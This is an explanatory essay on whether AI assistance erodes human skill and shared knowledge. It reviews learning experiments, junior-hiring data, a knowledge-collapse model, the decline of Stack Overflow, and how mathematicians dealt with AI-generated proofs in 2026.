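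That result exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and participants with AI could pass this filter without knowing any fractions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start, the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%.

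Studies like these depend on the comparison group not using AI. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin caught 35% of that group using it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. They moved to another platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their online participants not to use AI, so undetected cheating may have distorted their figures somewhat.

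### Evidence that AI can teach

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments on how AI affects people's skills and finds results ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts accounted for most of the gain, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

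The most encouraging field evidence comes from a study of 5,172 customer support agents at one company as it introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live conversations. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and that newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. Tsipursky notes that less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up the habits of better ones.

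The pattern is hard to explain unless the agents had learned something, although an outage is brief and isn't a designed test. The system showed them how a good colleague might answer, they decided what to send, and the customer reacted at once, so they were learning more like apprentices than like students copying a solution. The subject was also easier to learn, because agents can reuse polite and effective phrases from one call to the next, while a copied solution to an equation is of little use in an exam.

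A few longer studies suggest that the harm can last or build up. Fan reports that Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website for practice and contests that does not enforce any ban on AI. Those whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, but this association disappeared among programmers who also appeared on the rosters of elite competitions. They may have used AI to practise harder. Qualifying may also have selected the people who did, since a contest without AI tests what people can do on their own.

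### Fewer first jobs

A beginner can also fail to learn a job because nobody hires her. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have used American payroll records to follow young workers since chatbots appeared. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reported in 2025 that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment compared with firms that did not. The adopting firms did this mainly by hiring fewer juniors, and dismissals played little part.

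Economists disagree about the cause. The decline began around the end of 2022, when few firms were using AI for much. Interest rates had risen sharply that year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Software jobs are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. The within-firm comparison rules out a shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally, but not one that hits its most exposed jobs harder. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of chatbot use with official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. They studied much weaker tools than those of 2026, in a different labour market.

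The cause affects whether the jobs will come back. If interest rates are to blame, firms should hire juniors again when borrowing gets cheaper, and a few years of low recruitment will do little lasting damage. If AI now does the simple tasks that used to pay for a junior's training, firms have no such reason to start again, and each can hope that a competitor will train the experts it needs later. AI probably explains at least part of the 19% gap, since the gap has lasted this long, but how much is uncertain. The gap is also in employment, and nobody has yet shown how it has affected the supply of skilled thirty-year-olds.

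### What decides the outcome

The best predictor of skill in these studies is who does the difficult part of the work. Psychologists have long known that "desirable difficulties", such as struggling to recall something or to correct a mistake, often make learning last longer even though they worsen performance during practice. An assistant that removes these difficulties will tend to improve performance during practice but reduce learning, as the open chatbot did in Bastani's study. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably explains why they were better at finding errors afterwards.

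This explanation is likely but not proven, because researchers can't easily control how much people think for themselves, even when they assign a tool at random. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came close by varying the price of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the price was lower. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who worked more out themselves improved more. But participants still chose whether to pay, so finding the puzzles hard may have led some people both to buy more help and to learn less.

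More effort isn't always better, because beginners often don't know enough to make use of an open question. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students were much less likely to revise their work when the feedback only asked them to reflect than when it told them what to change. Feedback that did both worked best.

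How often people work unaided seems to matter most for keeping a skill they already have. The difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots supports this, as does the accountants' experience after a decade without doing the calculations. The Polish doctors fit less well, because they continued to practise without AI and still did worse. If that effect was real, it suggests that people might also need to pay some attention when they practise unaided.

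The remaining factor is feedback. Fan also reports a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large effect for a training exercise. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the AI does the work and people check it. Feedback also warns people when they are losing a skill. Wu and colleagues found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they would perform without it. A person who always has help will therefore tend to overrate what she can do alone, and so will her employer.

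### From months to generations

None of this evidence covers a generation. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of about ten minutes with AI, and Shen and Tamkin measured the effect of half an hour. Barcaui's surprise test came after a month and a half, and the Polish study covered six months. The accountants had relied on their program for over ten years, but the study included only a handful of them. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim in either direction about whole populations, because the experiments are small and the huge datasets on AI use don't record what people can do unaided.

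A ten-minute loss can't simply be multiplied by a working lifetime, because it could shrink or grow over time. It could shrink if people learn to use AI better, as some of the programmers did, or if schools change how they teach. It could also grow, since somebody who never learned fractions will struggle with algebra however good the teaching is. A proper test would give the same tasks, without assistance, to people who trained before AI and people who trained after it, with both groups ten or twenty years into their careers. The oldest members of the second group had barely started work in 2026, so by the time the results are in, many of the people who could have taught the missing skills will have retired.

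A country could become worse at mathematics on average and still have enough mathematicians to use and extend its records. The Codeforces data are somewhat encouraging on this point, because the programmers who reached elite competitions seem to have kept improving while using AI. But those programmers strongly wanted to qualify for a contest that barred AI. In a subject that machines had taken over completely, people would need some other reason to make the effort.

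## Would people still have reason to learn?

Most people learn a subject because they need it for something. A doctor reads up on a disease because she has a patient who may have it, and a programmer learns how memory works because his program keeps crashing. If a machine told them what to do, they would lose much of their motive to learn, even before they lost any skill.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, modelled mathematically where this could lead. The worst case is what they call knowledge collapse, a stable state in which shared general knowledge has fallen to zero. Their working paper is purely theoretical, and the collapse happens only under certain conditions. Acemoglu had won a Nobel prize in 2024, but for unrelated work on institutions. Kallel and El Louadi complain in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that people on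 social media were soon claiming that AI was mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge.

### Two things to get right

In the model everybody has a task, and doing it well means getting two things right. One is general and the same for everyone, such as how a disease works. The other concerns the person's own case, such as what is wrong with this particular patient. There are four main quantities:

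- X is general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community knows the general facts. At X = 0 nobody has any idea.
- e is the effort each person puts into learning. It costs her e^α/α, where α is a number greater than 1.
- τ_A is the accuracy of the AI's advice about a person's own case.
- I is sharing capacity, the number of people who pool what they learn, for instance through a profession or a website.

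In the simplest version a person succeeds only if she gets both parts right:

chance of success = G(X) × G(Y)

G converts precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. Y is the precision of what she knows about her own case. It is the sum of the precision of her initial knowledge, of what she has learned through effort, and of the information she gets from the AI (τ_A).

General knowledge raises the return to effort because the two chances multiply. Suppose an hour spent studying a patient raises a doctor's chance of getting the case right from 50% to 60%. If medicine understands the disease well, so that G(X) is 0.9, the hour adds nine percentage points to her chance of success. If G(X) is only 0.2, it adds two. But AI advice about the patient lowers the return to effort, because each further gain in Y is worth less than the one before. A doctor whose AI is already right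 about the patient 95% of the time has little to gain from another hour.

Her effort can also produce knowledge that helps others. She may notice that a drug works badly in older patients and tell her colleagues. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. He gets a working system, but a clear public explanation of the bug would mostly help strangers. In the model, nobody is paid for adding to shared knowledge. People add to it only as a by-product of trying to solve their own problems, so if an AI solves those problems for them, the contributions stop too, even though nobody chose that.

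### How general knowledge wears out

General knowledge needs constant renewal, because new diseases appear and new software replaces old. In the model it changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + Σ²

X is general knowledge in this period, and X′ is general knowledge in the next. People add c = λ_G·I·e, where λ_G is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, I is the number of people who share, and e is each person's effort. The world then changes, and Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date as a result.

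Knowledge is steady when X′ equals X. If we hold effort fixed for now and set Σ² to 0.1, this condition becomes X² + cX − 10c = 0. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

| Added each period (c) | Steady general knowledge (X) | Chance of getting the general part right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 77% |

Halving what people add (c) reduces general knowledge (X) by only a quarter, and cutting c by seven-eighths reduces X by about 59%. X can't rise above 10 however hard people work, because the world keeps changing. If effort is fixed, X erodes but doesn't collapse, since any positive c keeps it above zero.

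### The tipping point

In the full model, the effort people put into learning can change. When general knowledge shrinks, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, so people learn less, and general knowledge shrinks further. Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly people respond to the smaller reward for learning.

If a community's general knowledge, X, is already very low and falls to a quarter of that level, keeping it there takes about a sixteenth of the former effort, because the effort required is roughly proportional to X². The reward for effort falls by half, because at low levels of knowledge it is proportional to the square root of X. People put in effort until the burden of doing a little more would outweigh the reward, which makes their effort proportional to the reward raised to the power 1/(α − 1). If α is 1.5, halving the reward cuts effort to a quarter of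 its former level, which is more than the sixteenth required, so knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, effort drops to 1/32 and knowledge continues to fall.

The two rates are equal when α − 1 is 1/4. Below that value, collapse is locally stable, meaning that a community whose general knowledge gets close enough to zero will lose the rest. There can still be a stable state with plenty of general knowledge, with a tipping point between it and collapse. More accurate AI advice lowers the high-knowledge state and raises the tipping point. At some level of accuracy the two meet, and beyond that level the community's general knowledge falls to zero however much it started with.

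We can show this with the earlier example by setting α to 1.2 and assuming that people's own effort contributes only a small part of what they know about their cases. We start again at c = 2 and let AI advice reduce the private reward for effort.

| Fall in the private reward for effort | Added each period (c) | Steady general knowledge (X) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.58 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.59 |
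| 20% | 0.23 | 1.41 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

When the reward falls by 20%, the direct response to the AI alone would have left c at about 0.66. The spiral causes the rest of the decline. The high state disappears when the reward has fallen by about 24%, so somebody watching the first 20% would see a steady decline and might not expect the high state to disappear soon after.

An α this low means that a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4%, which is a very strong response. Economists usually find that a 1% change in wages changes hours of paid work by less than 1%. But people can leave a subject more easily than they can stop working, as young mathematicians did after the classification of finite simple groups. Kallel and El Louadi call the response of effort to reward the model's "unmeasured linchpin". They expect it to vary a lot between fields, because doctors and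 engineers face licensing rules and lawsuits whatever a machine can do. The model also omits curiosity as a reason to learn.

However, the condition on α matters less for superintelligence than this debate implies. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that even when α − 1 is above 1/4, general knowledge approaches zero as the AI's accuracy rises without limit, because people eventually gain almost nothing from effort. α therefore determines whether knowledge collapses when AI is moderately good, but only whether the decline is sudden or gradual when AI is near-perfect.

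### If machines do original research

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most open to empirical challenge, and they cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures biologists now use as shared knowledge. They add that AI can help people contribute to general knowledge, for example by turning a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report. The assumption is even harder to defend for a superintelligence, which would by definition be better at research than people.

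Acemoglu and his co-authors relax this assumption in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate without human learning. Machines add an amount s each period, so X + c in the equation becomes X + c + s. Zero is then no longer a steady state. In our example, if people add nothing and s is 2, X is 3.58 again. If s is 100, X is 9.16, close to the ceiling. Acemoglu and his co-authors take their examples of real machine discovery from fields with automatic checks, such as games and formal proofs. They warn that in other fields, systems may end up learning from their own output.

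This extension preserves X, but X is an odd measure of what people know because everyone in the model receives the community's general knowledge without effort and can use it perfectly. The model therefore doesn't distinguish between having a record and understanding it. A person in the model who had stopped learning would still benefit fully from an X of 9.16, but a real person who had stopped learning would be unable to use the records. If machines did the original research, the records would survive and probably grow very fast, but the model can't show whether anybody would understand them.

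Machine discoveries would also do little to restore the motive to learn. Better general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, but raising it (X) from 3.58 to 9.16 increases the chance of getting the general part right only from 94% to nearly 100%. That raises the reward for effort by about 6%, whereas accurate advice about people's own cases can remove almost all of the reward.

AI might instead help people pool what they know, which would raise I. In a second extension that allows for this, general knowledge still tends to zero unless sharing grows exponentially, and fast enough, as accuracy improves. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), examines pooling itself. People start with independent guesses and then talk to each other, so a group whose members talk mostly among themselves can get too much weight in the final consensus.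 An AI system trained on everyone's current opinions gives them a summary, they adopt some of it, and the next version trains on the result. If the system retrains too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves on having no AI across a range of plausible social networks. Several systems that each learn from the people who know one topic do better than one global system. AI could therefore help people share knowledge, but a single general-purpose chatbot does worst in this analysis.

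### Does good advice need an educated user?

Another assumption is that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. The paper's example is a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but can't treat them because she doesn't understand the disease. That makes sense for a human doctor working alone, but a superintelligent doctor would also understand the disease, so the patient would only have to take the tablets.

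If advice has some value on its own, two of the model's results change. First, people keep some reason to study their own cases even when X is zero, so they go on producing a little general knowledge and it never collapses completely, although very accurate AI would still drive their effort towards zero. The second and bigger change is to welfare. In the original model, losing general knowledge makes even perfect advice useless and leaves everybody worse off. Without that assumption, people could know almost nothing and live well for as long as the machines kept working. The most capable machines could therefore still lead people to stop learning, but the argument that people would suffer as a result is weakest for those machines.

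In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model, AI advice gets worse as general knowledge shrinks, and they treat this as the theory's most distinctive prediction. But the original model holds the quality of AI advice, τ_A, fixed. If AI advice keeps improving, that will be evidence against their version but little evidence either way about the original.

### Older teachers

Everyone in the model lives for one period and learns for the same reason. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that this leaves out the old. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that women evolved to live long past childbearing because grandmothers helped keep their grandchildren alive. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age. Robbins argues that experienced people similarly teach and correct others for the sake of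 those who depend on them, and for their own reputation. Experienced people would still have these reasons to teach even if AI removed a beginner's reason to learn.

Her teachers have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data. They add a fixed amount each period, so zero is no longer a steady state. Even if they contribute only 0.05, a fortieth of what everyone added at the start of our example, X settles at 0.68, almost a fifth of its original level. That is still a poor outcome, with only a 59% chance of getting the general part right.

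Today's experienced doctors learned medicine when they were young and needed it to treat patients. If young people stop learning it, older people will have little to teach in forty years. Robbins's teachers would delay the collapse by a working lifetime, which is valuable, but they would prevent it only if somebody also trained their replacements.

### Who learns from whom

The model in Ide (2025), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, includes two generations. People work first as novices and then as experts. A novice does routine tasks for an expert and, by working beside her, acquires exactly her level of tacit knowledge. Each active expert trains more than one novice. The weakest experts can't afford to hire anyone, so their methods disappear while better ones spread, which makes the economy grow.

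If machines take over some of the routine tasks, output rises immediately because the machines are better at them. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some young people train with worse experts, learn less, and later have less to teach. In Ide's numerical illustration, the number of novices per expert drops from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by 68%, but growth falls from about 30% a period to about 10%. Three periods later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and the gap keeps widening. Unemployment figures would not reveal the problem, because every novice has a job throughout.

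Novices would be willing to pay the best experts to train them, but in the model they have no savings and can't borrow, because a lender can't repossess a skill. They can offer only their labour in exchange for training, and the machines have made that labour less valuable. A top expert therefore automates the work that novices used to learn from.

Ide's result reverses if machines save experts enough supervision time, because each expert can then run more projects and take on more novices in total, which spreads good practice faster. He thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits his pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. The best support for that case comes from outside AI, in a study by Paul Oyer that Ide cites. It found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research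 for years afterwards.

In Ide's model, machines do only routine work and experts remain indispensable. If each expert needed less than one novice, growth would stop and some novices would have no one to learn from. A superintelligence could replace the experts too. Apprenticeship would then survive only where someone wanted it for its own sake, and a craft could disappear within a working lifetime.

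### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have asked and answered questions in public since 2008, is the best place to look for the first step of knowledge collapse. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 in December 2024. AI may not explain all of that 76.5% fall. A study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which both Acemoglu's team and their critics cite, compared the site with similar platforms and found a decline of about 25% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

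Most of the questions that disappeared were easy. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined most on topics that people had already discussed a lot, where AI had plenty of text to learn from.

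Advanced questions made up a larger share of a much smaller total, so their number probably fell. If 54% of all the questions in December 2024 were advanced, that would be about 13,800, compared with roughly 16,300 in the month of ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the percentages and the totals come from different samples, but it suggests that programmers were still asking many of the hard questions in public.

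Losing the easy questions may do little direct harm to Stack Overflow, since the site already had answers to most of them. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that newer users account for most of the decline while experienced contributors have stayed. The effect on people could be more serious, because some of those beginners would have become the experts who answer hard questions ten years later.

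The evidence from other sites is more mixed. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a study, which two of them co-wrote, as evidence that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. On the discussion site Reddit, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) finds no fall in requests for help in communities where people ask the kind of question a chatbot can answer, and rules out any decline greater than 3.4%. Its main comparison ends before the summer of 2023, when chatbots were much weaker. The figures for later years don't show an obvious collapse either, though protests and business deals at Reddit make them harder to interpret.

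This is reasonable evidence that people sometimes share less when AI can answer their questions, but it doesn't measure whether general knowledge has fallen. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on company websites, where researchers can't count it. Even then, the public would lose something, because a stranger with the same problem can't search somebody else's chat. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to, so the record of people's experience could keep growing while fewer people have access to it.

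### Making AI less accurate on purpose

In the model, more accurate AI advice helps people up to a point and then harms them, so Acemoglu and his co-authors consider a regulator who adds random noise to the advice. They find that the best policy of this kind is to suppress the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then allow it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for non-specialists, describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a cap.

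This policy would give users worse advice. Suppose an AI system's estimate of what is wrong with a patient is close enough 95% of the time. Adding noise as large as the system's own error would reduce that to about 83%, so about twelve more cases in a hundred would go wrong for someone who relied on the system alone. Some users would make up part of the difference by thinking harder, which is the purpose of the policy, but people who are ill or in a hurry may not be able to.

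The calculation leaves out much of this harm. It compares policies using average welfare over an infinite future, so a ten-year ban on medical AI wouldn't affect the result, because no temporary period does. A government could hardly ignore those ten years. The ban also has to come before general knowledge falls below the tipping point that would exist without any AI. After that, even suppressing AI completely won't bring the knowledge back.

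The permanent limit is hard to set because nobody has measured α and the best accuracy can be close to the level that causes collapse. When sharing capacity is very large, the best accuracy is 1/α of that level, or 83% of it if α is 1.2. In that case, a regulator who overestimated the collapse level by a quarter would set the limit above the true level. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that governments would have to coordinate internationally. They think limits in particular professions are more realistic, since law and medicine already have rules about who may give advice and how.

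If machines supply most general knowledge, there is much less reason to limit their accuracy, because the stock of general knowledge stays high without human effort. Users would be giving up accuracy mainly so that people had a reason to study.

Better sharing has none of these drawbacks and always improves welfare in the model, which is why Kallel and El Louadi prefer to support universities, professional bodies and open archives. But with α at 1.2 and sharing capacity already very large, a tenfold increase in that capacity raises the accuracy a community can tolerate by only about 0.9 units, and the next 0.9 would take another tenfold increase. Acemoglu and his co-authors don't analyse paying people to learn and to publish what they find. That would supply the missing reward directly and leave patients with the best advice available, but taxpayers would have to be willing to fund human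 experts in subjects where they no longer needed them.

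## Can people understand what machine researchers discover?

Such experts could work out what the machines had discovered and explain it to everyone else. Mathematicians had a chance to try this in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies released new proofs faster than anyone could read them. Mathematics should be one of the easier subjects to explain, because a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, while a machine that recommends a drug may give no reasons.

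### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had been looking for a situation in which they break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI published their 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally concluded that OpenAI had a correct proof.

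On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the manuscript. People who read the manuscript in September were therefore studying an argument that the computer had never checked. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

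On the same day, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of problems. The blog thezvi (2026) reports that one model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. OpenAI claimed to have formal versions of about 300 of the main results. It soon withdrew three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others, according to an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee published by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026).

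Three more results followed on 26 October. One was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they reviewed it. After complaints about the secrecy, they released everything on 25 November. In their statement for the committee, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills. The proof passed the stronger tests they devised, but it did not properly credit earlier work. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, denies that the result solves even half of the Clay problem. It also objects to OpenAI calling an accompanying theory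 a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, since that theory has no Higgs field.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely a formula estimates the number of primes below a given number. If it is true, the real count stays as close to the estimate as it can. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several news outlets repeated the figure, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called it a joke.

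In early December the main results stood as follows:

| Result | What people could read | Formal check | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 166-page manuscript | Code compiles but doesn't match the manuscript | Specialists believe the result |
| October release | 722 manuscripts, three since withdrawn | OpenAI claims about 300 | Experts still working through them |
| Yang–Mills existence | 1,147 pages | Basic theory passed the committee's tests | Critics dispute what it achieves |
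| Riemann hypothesis | At first only Lean code, then partial explanations | Certified with several independent checkers | Widely believed, not yet fully explained |

Formal acceptance takes longer. Before it awards a prize, the Clay institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. None of these results could have met those conditions by December.

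### What specialists got out of the texts

At first, people understood very little of what the machines discovered. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained more specifically that the paper doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or where else an idea might be useful. A colleague of Lee's looked up one of his favourite problems in the October release and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

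Some of this was written badly and in a hurry. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, told NPR that OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish a rough draft of his own, which he admitted wasn't well written either. By 20 November he, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had used AI heavily to produce a proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, called that proof human-readable in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ranked that day's three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, with Euler first, a new and stronger Navier–Stokes result second, and Riemann last. People who know a subject well can apparently turn machine output into something readable within months, at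 least when they helped to produce it.

People have also learned methods from a machine's proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that a week later mathematicians used the proof's techniques to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. They must have understood the techniques well enough to see that they would work on another problem.

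One of OpenAI's October papers claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The result made the number theorist Dongryul Kim's own work easier, but he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), an essay by a mathematician of 45 years' standing, argues that people can't apply mathematics unless they know why it works, but Kim's case suggests that this is too strong. Mathematicians can use a theorem without following its proof, as most of them already did with the classification of finite simple groups. But they can't adapt a proof they don't follow when they need a slightly different theorem.

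### How much of the Riemann proof can a person grasp?

The Riemann proof shows that there can be many stages between having a record of a proof and fully understanding it. Within five days of its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and had made a more readable version of about 300,000. A day later, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed that the short version passes the checks. He had already written an account of the proof's ideas with the help of three AI systems. His account divides the main argument into 15 steps, and one version of it runs to 265 pages and still has gaps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on those as well, and no independent person had yet reviewed them in full.

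On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a note of only six pages, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) outlines its argument:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the prime numbers, and look at it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Give the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power.

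2. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Suppose one of them doesn't. That zero would make the sum swing upwards so violently that its average would break through a particular ceiling.

3. So if the average always stays below the ceiling, there is no such zero and the hypothesis is true.

Holtz's note is an accurate and useful simplified account, but it leaves out the proof of the hardest part, that the average stays below the ceiling. Readers can find that proof in the Lean code or the long expositions. A mathematician who has read only the note can explain why the inequality matters, but has to trust that it holds.

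Being able to use a machine's method is different from fully understanding it. The people who solved the sum-product problem could do something new with the machine's technique. Full understanding would also include seeing why each part of the proof is needed and where the argument would fail if somebody changed it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't understand all the arguments in his own proof. He could, however, identify the step that had amazed him. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over numbers up to X. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

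Extending a proof used to be good evidence that somebody had understood it. On 29 November Axiom Math, an AI company, announced that it had extended the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions. The extension still depends on three assumptions that people have to compare with published theorems. Even if the extension holds up, outsiders can't easily tell how much of it any person understood.

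### What mathematicians want from a proof

The American mathematician William Thurston wrote about this problem before machines could cause it. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians' main task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that task. He had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was answering all its good questions. Thurston believed that many remained. His papers had given other mathematicians answers, but they wanted to learn how he thought. When he moved to another area of geometry, he spent far more time explaining the background, and the area grew.

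Machines could drive researchers out of a field, much as the classification of finite simple groups did. But Thurston's second attempt is encouraging, because his results were no less impressive and people stayed when he taught the material.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September saying that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians had diverged. For mathematicians, they wrote, solving a problem is a way to reach conceptual understanding. An AI company can get most of what it wants from the solution alone. Kontorovich said that the companies value theorems mainly as great marketing. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, doubts that proof is the central activity of mathematics. He compares his own work to storytelling, in which proofs are part of the grammar.

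OpenAI said it released the October papers to enable further progress and had taken advice from an independent group of mathematicians. There is a good case for publishing quickly. The release included a claimed proof of the unique games conjecture, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for much of her career. If OpenAI had kept the proof secret until somebody wrote a readable version, she might have spent several more years on a problem that a machine had already solved. Mathematicians were also angry when the Yang–Mills proof stayed private. They can reasonably ask for papers that are both prompt and readable, but if they have to choose, an unreadable proof is probably better than a secret one because other people can start to work on it. 字母榜 (2026) reported in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* that OpenAI also recruited outside experts to check the proofs of the late October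 results and write explanations.

Other mathematicians expect AI to do much of the explaining. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and look for counterexamples. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to criticise it, then reads it critically himself. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no point in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

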